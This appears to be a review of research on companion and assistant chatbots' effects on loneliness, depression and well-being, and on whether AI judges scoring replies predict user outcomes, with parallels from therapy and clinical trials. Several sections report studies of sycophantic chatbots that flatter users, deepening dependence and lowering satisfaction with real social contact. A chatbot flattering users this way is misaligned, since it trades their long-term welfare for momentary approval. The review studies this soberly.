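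Software counted how often people in the transcripts shared opinions, feelings, experiences or facts about themselves. The count rose fastest among people whose chatbot had a memory, but in the questionnaires they did not report sharing more than anyone else. Software can therefore detect behavior that users don't notice in themselves. This was another exploratory result, though, and telling a chatbot more about oneself isn't necessarily good or bad.

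### Companions and flatterers

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to either text with Replika, a popular companion app, or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. The word-game group provided a comparison with people who were assigned no chatbot, which most other trials lack. Using Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships.

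People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it had a bigger effect, whether harmful or helpful, on their relationships with family and friends. Participants rated the effect on a scale from harmful to helpful, with 4 as neutral, and the researchers used the distance from 4, so answers of 2 and 6 both scored 2. The result doesn't support rubrics that penalize humanlike behavior, because the people who felt the largest effects may have felt helped.

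*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports a more positive result. Participants talked to either a chatbot or another person, then immediately completed a three-item loneliness scale. This result need not conflict with the longer trials, since the warm chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' study also lifted people's mood, but only briefly.

Trials give welfare rubrics the most support on sycophancy. Anderson and colleagues cite experiments by Cheng and co-authors in which sycophantic models made people more dependent on the chatbot and less inclined to act considerately towards others. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people and 12,766 conversations. One ran for three weeks, longer than Cheng's experiments, with a sample that matched the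 US census. By the end of it, people were nearly as likely to take a personal problem to the sycophantic chatbot as to close friends and family, and were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions.

Most people who could choose between response styles still preferred the sycophantic one, because it made them feel most understood. An AI judge that rated this style lower would have contradicted most users' preference, but the later results on social satisfaction would have supported its verdict. The results on general well-being would not have, since *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* reports that Ibrahim and colleagues found little change there.

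The effects of sycophancy and warmth are hard to separate. When Kirk and colleagues ran a standard test on their steered model, the sycophancy score rose from 37% at the coldest setting they tried to 89% at the warmest. Their participants may have become attached partly because the warm chatbots kept agreeing with them. A developer could test this by training two equally warm chatbots, only one of which will disagree with users.

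### Why so many of the results are null

| Trial | People | Length | What differed between groups | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults | 4 weeks, 5 to 10 minutes each weekday | Warmth of the chatbot | Separation distress up 6 points out of 100; emotional health 0.00 SD |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 UK adults | One 20-minute chat, follow-up after 2 to 3 weeks | Talking about a problem or a hobby | More advice followed; well-being −0.02 |
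| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 adults | 5 days, 15 to 20 minutes a day | Personal information given to the chatbot | No difference in closeness, overreliance or regret |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults | 3 weeks, at least 10 minutes a day | Replika or word games | No significant effect on social health |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3,075 adults across five studies | 3 weeks in the longest study | Sycophancy | Lower satisfaction with real-world social interactions |
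| *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* | 625 US ChatGPT users | 2 weeks, follow-up 2 weeks later | Giving up AI for 14 days or for 1 day | Loneliness down 0.10 SD, then 0.16 SD |

A null result can mean that the trial was too small to find an effect. The smallest effect that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting is about 2.8 times its standard error. For Kirk and colleagues, the interval of ±0.05 SD implies a standard error of about 0.026, so they would probably have detected a difference of 0.07 SD. For Luettgau and colleagues the figure is similar, at about 0.08. For Guingrich and Graziano, with about 91 people per group, it is

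2.8 × √(1/91.5 + 1/91.5) = 0.41 SD

or about 0.25 SD if people's first and last scores correlated at 0.8 and the analysis adjusted for this. Replika could thus have made people moderately more or less lonely without the trial detecting it. Low power doesn't explain the other two results.

Kirk and colleagues' participants had about 20 conversations of at most ten minutes each, or less than four hours in total. Their use may have been too light to affect well-being, as it may have been in the OpenAI and MIT trial. Four weeks was also too short to show whether attachment would cause harm later. Separation distress was still rising when Kirk and colleagues' trial ended, so harm could come once people had organized more of their lives around the chatbot. But participants already liked the warm chatbots less by the end, so they could just as easily have become bored.

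The third possibility is that the differences between these chatbots do not matter much to the average person's well-being. Most of the trials compared one chatbot with another, so a trial could find no difference even if both chatbots helped people or both harmed them. Luettgau and colleagues also looked for individuals who got worse. In every group, including the people who had talked about hobbies, about 6 to 8% of participants gave answers that crossed the usual threshold for depression or anxiety between the first session and the follow-up. A single chat with a filtered chatbot is a mild test, so we can infer little from it about someone in a crisis who talks to a chatbot all night.

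If the differences are this small, it is very hard to test a judge on individual users. Suppose one model variant leaves people 0.05 SD better off than another, the largest difference in emotional health that fits Kirk and colleagues' interval. Suppose too that a judge always gives the better variant the higher score. In a trial with equal groups, the correlation between the judge's scores and users' well-being would be

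r = 0.05 / √(0.05² + 4) = 0.025

even though the judge picked the right variant every time. Everything else that happened to people that month would swamp it. A researcher could detect the judge's success only by comparing averages across thousands of users of each variant.

### Human contact that AI replaces

The deactivation trial compared using AI with not using it, so it could detect effects that all chatbots share. Between May and July 2026, a Stanford-led team recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to stop for $40 a week. Half gave up AI assistants for 14 days, and the other half, the control group, gave them up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked participants' ChatGPT histories for messages sent from other devices.

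During the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the group without AI than in the control group. The group without AI also reported more support from friends and family and more in-person contact, and the gap in contact grew over the two weeks, according to daily reports. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD among the 442 people who answered a final survey. General well-being and emotional state did not change significantly at either point.

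These people had been using ChatGPT as a tool rather than a companion. For 84%, productivity was the most frequent use, and only 3% of the conversations the team collected were about relationships or personal reflection. The researchers' explanation is displacement, in which AI takes over tasks that used to involve other people. For example, someone might ask ChatGPT for a recipe instead of ringing their mother, or brainstorm with it instead of with a colleague. When the team asked people in the group without AI how their social lives had changed, about 8% of the answers mentioned turning to others for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Another 9% mentioned having more time or fewer distractions, and 42% described little or no change.

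The team also tested whether changes in people's social lives after one week could explain the lower loneliness at the end of the trial. Spending more time with others and being more satisfied with that time each seemed to explain part of the effect. The analysis was exploratory, and the team had randomized AI use but not socializing, so people who socialized more in the first week may have differed in other ways.

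The size of the effect is uncertain. The p-value of 0.028 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.19 to −0.01 SD, and any estimate smaller than about 0.09 would have missed the usual threshold for significance. If the true effect were 0.05, only an overestimate could have been significant. The apparent growth from 0.10 to 0.16 could also easily be due to chance. Participants knew which group they were in, so those who had agreed to give up AI for two weeks may have expected to see more of their friends and made a point of doing so.

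The control group also had more dropouts: 26% missed the survey at the end of the two weeks, compared with 14% of those who gave up AI for the full period, who stood to earn an $80 bonus instead of $5.71. This imbalance is unlikely to explain the difference of 0.10 in loneliness. If dropouts were otherwise alike in the two groups, the extra people missing from the control group would have had to end up about 0.7 SD less lonely than those who stayed in it to cancel out the difference, a very large change for two ordinary weeks.

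If displacement is real, a judge that scores one reply at a time cannot detect it. The recipe is accurate, clear and what the user asked for, so it deserves a high score on any sensible rubric, but the transcript doesn't show the phone call it replaced. A rubric could reward the chatbot for suggesting that users ask someone they know. That might be good advice after a breakup but would be annoying in reply to a question about a spreadsheet, and the trial did not test whether such suggestions lead to more contact.

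A judge that read a user's whole history might do better, for instance by noting which questions the user once took to other people. But it would need to know more than how much someone uses AI, because in this trial people who spent more time with AI each day did not benefit more from giving it up. People who had had a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more, possibly because they had had more time to lose the habit of asking other people.

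## Chat histories and surveys linked to well-being

Most people in the randomized trials chatted for a few minutes a day over a few weeks, on a schedule that researchers set. Other researchers study people's ordinary chatbot use. They ask people to describe their habits or donate their chat histories, then compare these with the same people's answers to questionnaires. A donated history can go back years and includes conversations that people started for their own reasons. These samples can also include people who are rare in trials, such as those who talk to a chatbot about suicide. The drawback is that how people feel affects how they choose to use the chatbot.

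### ChatGPT histories and depression

Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, came closest to testing an AI judge in this way. In spring 2026 they recruited 766 ChatGPT users in the US, the UK and Canada, who donated 187,093 conversations and filled in the PHQ-8 depression questionnaire. Of these users, 195 scored 10 or more, the usual threshold for probable depression. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then labeled the conversations.

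To measure sycophancy, the judge read a whole conversation and rated from 1 to 5 how much it agreed with eight statements about ChatGPT, such as that it flattered the user excessively. The average was 3.86 for people at or above the depression threshold and 3.83 for people below it, a difference of 0.08 SD. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a random person from the first group would have a higher score than a random person from the second about 52% of the time. The true difference could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.08 and 0.24 SD, so a weak link is still possible.

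One part of the score, uncritical agreement, differed more (1.58 against 1.42, d = 0.29), but the difference was no longer distinguishable from zero after Sehgal and colleagues adjusted for topic, ChatGPT model, date and user characteristics. People with more symptoms more often brought up subjects on which ChatGPT tends to be supportive, which may explain the original gap.

Even the direction of that gap is uncertain. The overall score of 3.83 is higher than all three of its parts (1.42 for agreement, 3.45 for obsequiousness and 3.80 for excitement), which would be impossible if it were a plain average of the eight ratings. An agreement score of 1.42 would also mean that ChatGPT hardly ever supported what its users said, which is hard to believe. Two of the three agreement items ask whether the assistant disagreed with the user or questioned their assumptions, so their ratings need reversing.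 If the published agreement score is the average of those two items without the reversal, ChatGPT challenged people with more symptoms slightly more often, not less.

The judge's labels for what users wrote separated the groups better. People above the threshold sought support in 11.3% of the conversations checked for this, compared with 5.3% for the others (d = 0.46). Conversations in which users blamed themselves or felt worthless were rarer but showed a similar difference (d = 0.45). Time of day separated the groups nearly as well as these labels. People above the threshold had 14.2% of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., compared with 9.7% for the others (d = 0.36).

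ChatGPT suggested seeing a professional about equally often in both groups (16.9% and 16.0% of the health exchanges that the judge checked). Many welfare rubrics reward such referrals, so a judge using one would have scored the two groups similarly on this item. The similar rates could mean that ChatGPT missed signs of depression, or that most of these exchanges were about problems such as sore knees, which called for the same advice whoever was asking.

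Sehgal and colleagues also tried to predict which people were above the threshold from language alone. Their best model used the kinds of words that users wrote, such as pronouns and expressions of anxiety, and not the judge's scores. It reached an AUROC of 0.591. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person above the threshold than to a randomly chosen person below it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. At its usual cutoff, the model flagged 49% of the people above the threshold. Only 34% of the people it flagged were above the threshold, compared with 25% of the whole sample.

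Everyone took the PHQ-8, which asks about the previous two weeks, only once. The typical participant had used ChatGPT in 13 different months, so most of the conversations came before the period the questionnaire covers. Without an earlier PHQ-8 score, nobody can tell whether a person with a sycophantic ChatGPT had become more depressed, recovered a little or stayed the same. Sehgal and colleagues repeated their analysis of topics, timing and wording using only the last 14 to 90 days of chats, and most of the differences remained. That helps show that the labels reflect people's current state, but it can't show whether that state had changed.

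The judge, GPT-4o mini, also rated sycophancy in only about 13% of the conversations, those about health and 1,000 others chosen at random. Sehgal and colleagues call these labels exploratory and did not validate them. If the judge is poor at recognizing sycophancy, a real link between it and depression would look weaker than it is.

### Companionship on Character.AI

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters, including friends, romantic partners and therapists. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who use the service. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026. Participants answered six questions about topics such as life satisfaction, loneliness and belonging, and 237 of them also donated a total of 4,664 chat sessions.

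Only 11.8% of participants chose companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "partner". One language model summarized each donated chat session, and another classified the summary. Three human annotators agreed with 93% of the classifications they checked. Of the donors, 92.9% had at least one session classified as companionship. Some of those sessions were role-play, where a declaration of love may be part of a story.

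All three measures of companionship were associated with lower well-being. People who gave companionship as their main reason scored about half a point lower on a seven-point scale than people with other reasons (a coefficient of −0.48). The coefficient was −0.32 for people's own descriptions and −0.27 for the share of companionship sessions in their chats. This is fairly good evidence that a machine's labels for conversations can help indicate how users are doing. But the labels record what people came for, so a kind, sensible companion and a manipulative one would get the same label, and the result doesn't show whether better replies help.

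The findings on disclosure are less certain. Among people who used the app mainly for companionship, each additional SD of willingness to share personal matters with a chatbot was associated with 0.30 lower well-being (0.08 − 0.38), compared with 0.08 higher well-being among those who used it mainly for other reasons. This pattern was not significant when Zhang and colleagues used people's descriptions to identify companionship, and they could not fit the equivalent model to the chat data.

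According to Stanford University (2026), Zhang and Zhao suspect that disclosure works less well with chatbots partly because a chatbot cannot confide in return. A simpler explanation may be that many people who disclosed a lot were already distressed and would have reported low well-being however the chatbot replied. Conversations with a lot of disclosure were often about emotional distress (60.8%) and sometimes about suicidal thoughts (18.0%).

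### The same users a year later

The team then surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Living with AI Companions*). They tested whether use at the first survey was related to well-being at the second among people who had started with similar well-being.

Intensity of use, companionship and disclosure had almost no direct link to well-being. Their coefficients were −0.03 or −0.04, and none was distinguishable from zero. Zhang and colleagues found small indirect links. People who used the app intensively at the start tended to do so a year later (0.42), and intensive users at that point had slightly lower well-being (−0.08). Multiplying these coefficients gives an indirect link of −0.03.

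The −0.08 links two answers from the same follow-up survey, so it could just as well mean that unhappy people turn to the app. The same problem affects the finding that heavier users spent less time with others in person, and that less time in person went with lower well-being. It is plausible that using the app displaces time with others, but the trial in which people gave up AI is better evidence for this. Zhang and colleagues also simulated use between the surveys by blending each person's two answers, and the link with well-being shrank as they gave the earlier answer more weight. This would happen if low well-being drives people to the app, but also if the app causes harm that wears off within months.

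Another limitation is that 63% of participants did not return. Many had left Prolific, the service that recruited them, but people with higher well-being and heavier use at the start were also less likely to come back. The analysis includes a statistical correction for such differences, but its accuracy depends on assumptions about why people did not return.

Well-being at the start was by far the best predictor of well-being at the end, with a coefficient of about 0.75. Nobody scored transcripts in this follow-up, so it can't show whether a judge's scores would improve on that prediction.

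### Loneliness and chatbot use over time

More frequent surveys make it easier to see which change came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia four times over a year. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. In each survey, 26% to 30% said they had used chatbots socially in the past four months, for instance to chat or get advice on a life decision.

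People who felt more emotionally isolated at one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes by the next. More social use also predicted more isolation four months later. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but greater use did not predict a loss of connection.

Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that a person's general sense of connection is stable, so chatbot use would first affect passing feelings of isolation. That is reasonable, but isolation was measured with a single question, and a bad week can easily change someone's answer. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution. They also asked about breakups, moves and other major events that might have affected both chatbot use and loneliness. A friendship that faded over several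 months would not have shown up in the answers, though it could lead someone to chat more in spring and feel lonelier by summer.

Other studies give mixed results. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that usage did not directly predict loneliness, but personality, social network size and problematic use were related to it. In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, which used three surveys, students who felt supported by chatbots were later less lonely but also more anxious around other people, and that anxiety predicted more loneliness. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compared Reddit users before and after they started using AI companions with similar users who had not. The effects were mixed and included more language about loneliness and suicidal thoughts.

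### What adjusting for earlier well-being leaves behind

| Study | People | What software labeled | When people reported well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | 766 | Users' messages and ChatGPT's replies | Once |
| Zhang and colleagues, first survey | 1,131, of whom 237 donated chats | Reasons for chatting, and disclosure | Once |
| Zhang and colleagues, follow-up | 1,182, then 439 | Users' descriptions of their chatbots | Twice, a year apart |
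| Folk and Dunn | 2,149 | None | Up to four times in a year |

Only Sehgal and colleagues scored how the chatbot treated its users, and they measured depression once. The next step is to have similar participants take the PHQ-8 twice, a few months apart, and check whether higher-scored replies were associated with improvement. This would test whether the scores predict how users fare. It still could not show that the replies helped, because people who are doing badly may receive higher-scored replies, as the lonely users did in the earlier example of confounding.

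Adjusting for each person's starting symptoms removes most of this confounding, but not all of it, because questionnaires are imperfect. Suppose that true well-being at the start has a correlation of 0.2 with the judge's score, about as strong as the link between depression and support-seeking in Sehgal and colleagues' data. Suppose that starting and later answers correlate at 0.75, as in the Character.AI follow-up, that 12% of the variation in the starting answers is noise, and that the replies have no effect at all. The noise lowers the score's correlation with the starting answers to 0.188, while its correlation with later well-being is 0.160. After adjustment, the score and later well-being still have a correlation of

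(0.160 − 0.188 × 0.75) / √((1 − 0.188²) × (1 − 0.75²)) = 0.03

A correlation of 0.03 would seldom matter, but the real effects of replies may be just as small. In the earlier example of a judge that always picks the better of two model variants, the correlation was 0.025, which the same adjustment would raise to about 0.04. Imperfect questionnaires alone could therefore produce a false correlation nearly as large as the real one, and surveying more people would not remove it.

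### Estimating well-being from a profile

A company might want a judge to do something more modest, such as find users who are doing badly, whatever the cause. In *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) tested how well models estimate a person's well-being when given a good deal of information about that person. They turned the World Values Survey answers of 64,000 people, 1,000 in each of 64 countries, into short profiles covering income, health, work, marital status, sense of freedom and more. Four models estimated each person's satisfaction with life from 0 to 10, and the team compared the estimates with what people had reported.

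In an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), the models were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for an ordinary regression. The paper equates a shift of 0.4 points with the effect of a major event such as unemployment or marriage, so even the best models' average error was about four times that. The regression had an advantage because the team fitted it to the reported satisfaction of 80% of the sample and tested it on the rest, while the models had no such answers to learn from. But most welfare judges also have only a prompt and no data on outcomes.

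The largest errors were for people who rated their lives at 4 or below. The regression had this problem too, because cautious estimates stay near the middle of a scale, but it was worse for the models. These errors matter most to a company looking for users in trouble. One of the four models was GPT-4o mini, which labeled the ChatGPT histories.

The errors were partly systematic, so averaging over many people would not fix them. After adjustment for income, health and similar factors, average satisfaction in the 64 countries ranged from 2.1 points below the US level to 1.0 above it. The models' estimates mostly stayed within half a point of the US level, even though each profile named the country. The models also tended to give too much weight to education and too little to income and a sense of freedom.

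An experiment with made-up facts suggests that one reason is the models' reliance on similar wording. The team gave the models fake research papers linking, for example, hearing unicorn voices every day to higher satisfaction and having a dinosaur companion to lower satisfaction. The models then estimated satisfaction for people with habits that the papers never mentioned but whose wording fell between the two, such as befriending creatures that speak in riddles. Three of the four models shifted their estimates according to how closely the wording matched that of the habits in the papers. A welfare judge with the same weakness might give high scores to replies that sound like good advice about friendship, even if they wouldn't lead anyone to see a friend.

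Supplying correct information helped only partly. When Pataranutaporn and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Haiku that life satisfaction is usually lower in sub-Saharan Africa, its estimates for four countries there improved, but its estimates for countries elsewhere also changed. They conclude that models' estimates should not replace people's own reports. The models they tested are well behind the best of late 2026, and newer ones may do better. A judge of conversations would have a harder task in some respects, since users rarely mention their income or how free they feel, and predicting how they will feel months later is harder than estimating how they feel now.

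## Ratings tested against outcomes in therapy, medicine and teaching

For decades, psychotherapy researchers have run the kind of test that researchers have only begun to run on chat histories. They record therapy sessions, have trained raters score the recordings on a written scale, and compare the scores with how each patient's symptoms change. The scales are much like welfare rubrics. An adherence rating measures how closely the therapist kept to the methods that a type of therapy prescribes, and a competence rating measures how skillfully the therapist used them. Some training courses require good ratings before a therapist can qualify, on the assumption that patients of higher-rated therapists recover better.

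### Expert ratings of therapists

Webb, DeRubeis and Barber (2010), in *Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome*, pooled 36 studies of whether ratings of therapists' adherence and competence predict patients' outcomes. The average correlation with outcomes was 0.02 for adherence and 0.07 for competence, and neither was distinguishable from zero. The link with competence was stronger in studies of depression and in studies that did not control for the alliance, the working relationship between therapist and patient. Some of what raters scored as skill may therefore have been a good relationship.

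*Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* (Power, Noble and colleagues, 2022) covered 62 studies, many of them newer and with better rating scales. It again found no clear link between adherence and outcomes, but a small one for competence. The alliance predicts outcomes much better. Fluckiger (2018) pooled 295 studies with more than 30,000 patients and found a correlation of 0.28 between alliance and outcomes, with almost the same result for therapy over the internet.

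| Rating | Review | Evidence | Correlation with outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence | Webb and colleagues | 32 estimates | 0.02 |
| Adherence | Power and colleagues | 37 samples | 0.06 |
| Competence | Webb and colleagues | 17 estimates | 0.07 |
| Competence | Power and colleagues | 32 samples | 0.17 |
| Competence, allowing for differences between therapists | Power and colleagues | 7 samples | 0.03 |
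| Alliance | Fluckiger | 295 studies | 0.28 |

Some therapists get better results than others whatever techniques they use, perhaps because they are easier to talk to. If those therapists also get higher competence ratings, the ratings will predict outcomes even if the rated techniques do nothing. In the seven studies that allowed for this, the link was 0.03 instead of 0.17. But those studies had only 517 patients between them, and the interval runs from −0.15 to 0.21, so the true figure could still be 0.17. Comparisons between chatbots have the same problem, since a model with a better manner may also happen to score higher on the rubric.

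Another reason for the low correlations may be that the therapists were too alike. Many worked in clinical trials, where researchers train and supervise therapists so that everyone delivers the treatment properly. Suppose a rating has a correlation of r with outcomes among therapists in general, and training shrinks the spread of ratings to a fraction u of its usual size. The correlation among the trained therapists is then

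r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.3 and u = 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.16. Power and colleagues argue on these grounds that the link may be stronger in ordinary practice. Results still vary between studies, and HCPLive's *Study finds no link between therapist CBT skill and patient outcomes* reports a recent null result. Comparisons between one company's model variants have the same problem. If training has pushed all the variants to between 8 and 9 on the same rubric, their scores will predict very little, even if the rubric measures something important.

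Therapists also adapt to each patient, and Stiles, Honos-Webb and Surko argue in *Responsiveness in Psychotherapy* that this makes simple correlations untrustworthy. Suppose three patients with a phobia need two, five and eight sessions of facing what they fear, and a good therapist gives each of them the right number, so all three recover. A researcher who plotted sessions against recovery would see a flat line and might conclude that the sessions were useless, though nobody would have recovered without them. In line with this, *Treatment adherence*, a study of psychodynamic therapy, found better outcomes among therapists who varied how closely they followed the method with the same patient. That variation accounted for about 10% of the differences in outcome, while a correlation of 0.06 for average adherence accounts for less than half a percent. Averaging an AI judge's scores over a user's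 conversations would lose the information about variation.

The patient can affect the rating, too. Barber, Crits-Christoph and Luborsky (1996), in *Effects of Therapist Adherence and Competence on Patient Outcome*, followed 29 depressed patients through 16 weekly sessions. Therapists followed the prescribed interpretative techniques more closely in the third session with patients whose depression had lifted more by then, presumably because the techniques are easier to follow with someone who is responding to therapy. A rating from late in treatment can therefore appear to predict an improvement that has already happened. Power and colleagues may have made this problem worse by using the rating closest to the end of treatment when a study had ratings for several sessions.

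The same doubt applies to the alliance, since patients who are getting better have reason to like their therapist. Patients often rate the alliance themselves, though, and they know things about their own lives that nobody could learn from a recording. The alliance's record of predicting outcomes is some reason to doubt rubrics that deduct points whenever a chatbot builds a relationship with the user. But it doesn't show that chatbots should try to be liked. An alliance also includes agreeing on what to work on and doing that work, and the warm chatbots in Kirk and co-authors' trial made people more attached without improving their emotional health.

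### Online therapy coded by machine

The nearest precedent for a validated AI judge comes from ieso, a company that provides cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) in England by instant messaging. Every session produces a full transcript, and before each one patients fill in questionnaires on depression (the PHQ-9, a close relative of the PHQ-8) and anxiety (the GAD-7).

Ewbank, Cummins and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Association Between Psychotherapy Content and Clinical Outcomes Using Deep Learning*, trained a model to sort each therapist message into one or more of 24 categories, such as CBT techniques for changing thoughts and behavior, or talk unrelated to therapy. They ran it on 90,934 transcripts and calculated how much of each category every patient had received. Then they tested whether these amounts were linked to reliable improvement, meaning a fall in symptoms too large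 to be explained by questionnaire error. The final analysis included 14,899 patients.

Patients who received more of the CBT techniques were more likely to improve (odds ratio 1.11, interval 1.06 to 1.17) and to stay engaged with treatment (1.20). Those who received more talk unrelated to therapy were less likely to do either (0.89 and 0.88). These are small differences. An odds ratio of 1.11 turns a 50% chance of improving into 52.6%. If the ratios are for a difference of one SD in quantity, as is common, 1.11 corresponds to a correlation of about

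ln(1.11) / √(ln(1.11)² + π²/3) = 0.104 / 1.817 = 0.06

which is as weak as the correlation Webb and colleagues found for experts' ratings of competence. The difference is that a machine can read enough sessions for a weak link to show. A study with 14,899 patients has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.02. With 90 patients, the average for the samples that Power and colleagues reviewed, the correlation has to be about 0.30.

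Ewbank and colleagues' model only labeled the kinds of things therapists wrote. The patients' questionnaires then showed which kinds went with recovery, so nobody had to decide in advance how many points to deduct for small talk. Most developers of welfare judges set the weights first, but a developer with outcome data could have the judge report separate features of a reply and set the weights afterward.

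The study can't show that more CBT techniques would have helped any particular patient. A patient who has had a very bad week may spend the session talking about it instead of working on CBT techniques, and may also end up no better. According to IEEE EMBS, the team also compared outcomes with other session content, including praise from the therapist, discussion of how the patient had changed, and planning. Therapists have more opportunity for all of these with patients who are already recovering.

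Later studies with similar methods have examined what both patients and therapists say. *Artificial intelligence-based psychotherapy*, a review, describes a second study from the ieso team in which patients who wrote that they wanted or intended to change were more likely to improve. *Association of machine learning rated supportive counseling skills with psychotherapy outcome* (Zhang, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) reports better outcomes for clients whose therapists explored their experience and expressed understanding. Chatbots often score points on welfare rubrics for the same two skills, so this finding gives some support to those rubric items, at least when a human therapist uses the skills.

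### From therapists to therapy chatbots

Language models can now do this scoring from a prompt alone. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini score 1,573 sessions with 37 clients. Its scores agreed fairly well with human raters' scores (between 0.60 and 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect). When a therapist's message was more empathetic or asked the client to go deeper, the client revealed slightly more in the next message. The researchers called such responses "client outcomes" but did not track anyone's symptoms. Rapport in one session was not even associated with how much clients disclosed in the next.

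Studies that score a therapy chatbot's transcripts and then follow the users' symptoms are hard to find. *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement* (2025), which examines an AI tool for patients in group therapy, comes fairly close. Among 100 patients who had used the tool for both interactive CBT exercises and educational reading, those who did relatively more exercises attended more appointments (r = 0.30), dropped out less (r = −0.25) and improved more. However, the researchers counted which activities patients completed and did not rate the quality of the AI's replies, and patients who chose exercises over reading were probably more motivated to begin with.

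Trials of the chatbots themselves are more common. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 14 randomized trials and found that generative chatbots reduced problems such as depression and anxiety by an average of 0.30 SD, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.59. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found no significant effect for chatbots built on language models, but a small significant effect on depression (0.27) for older, scripted chatbots.

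The spread of effects matters more here than the average. The first team estimated that the effect in a new trial could fall anywhere from a harm of 0.85 SD to a benefit of 1.67 SD. A judge that could tell good chatbots from bad ones would be most useful when they differ this much. Researchers could already test whether a judge can do this, because each trial has an effect on symptoms and a set of transcripts that a judge could score.

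### Better medical notes, similar patients

Medicine has tested ratings in randomized trials, which avoid most of the confounding in therapy research. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, built AI Consult, a tool that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. In an early evaluation, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), doctors who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool.

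In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then followed the patients. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have three years of medical training, to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts who rated 2,000 of the visits again preferred the work done with AI. With the tool, the odds of being judged appropriate were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the estimate was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

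The ratings may still have been right. Most of the patients had infections or fevers, and about 98% avoided treatment failure with or without AI, so better care could not have raised that figure much. Most people who ask a chatbot for advice will also be fine whatever it replies. In addition, clinicians often ignored the tool. Experts judged 92% of a sample of its most serious warnings safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed only 20% of them in full. Finally, AI may have improved the notes more than the care, since the tool responds to what the clinician has written down and the experts graded those notes.

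*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that could distinguish the quality of the notes from the quality of the care. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, health workers examined a patient, wrote a care plan, received feedback from a language model and revised the plan. A physician then examined the same patient independently and compared the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. Three academic physicians who had never met the patients made the same comparison for some of the cases, using the written notes.

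The academics preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infections and anemia showed that the AI's feedback led health workers to drop some unnecessary malaria tests but add unnecessary tests for the other two conditions. The feedback did not help them detect significantly more disease. The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and following one was about as likely to move the plan's tests and prescriptions away from the physician's as towards them. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were barely better than chance at picking the useful ones, but they reported that the feedback was helpful.

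Like the academics, an AI judge of user welfare has only a written record to go on. The academics' record included the examining physician's notes, which most AI judges don't have, and they still disagreed with the on-site physicians. However, the on-site physicians may have favored plans that resembled their own, and for ethical reasons nobody received treatment based on the AI's feedback, so the trial could not measure effects on health.

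In these trials a professional stood between the AI and the patient. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) tested whether people could use AI without a professional's help. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do. Some could consult one of three language models, and a control group used whatever source they liked. The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the scenarios directly. People who consulted the same models named one less than 34.5% of the time, which was no better than the control group. Another language model playing the user did better than the real people, so simulated conversations did not reveal the problem.

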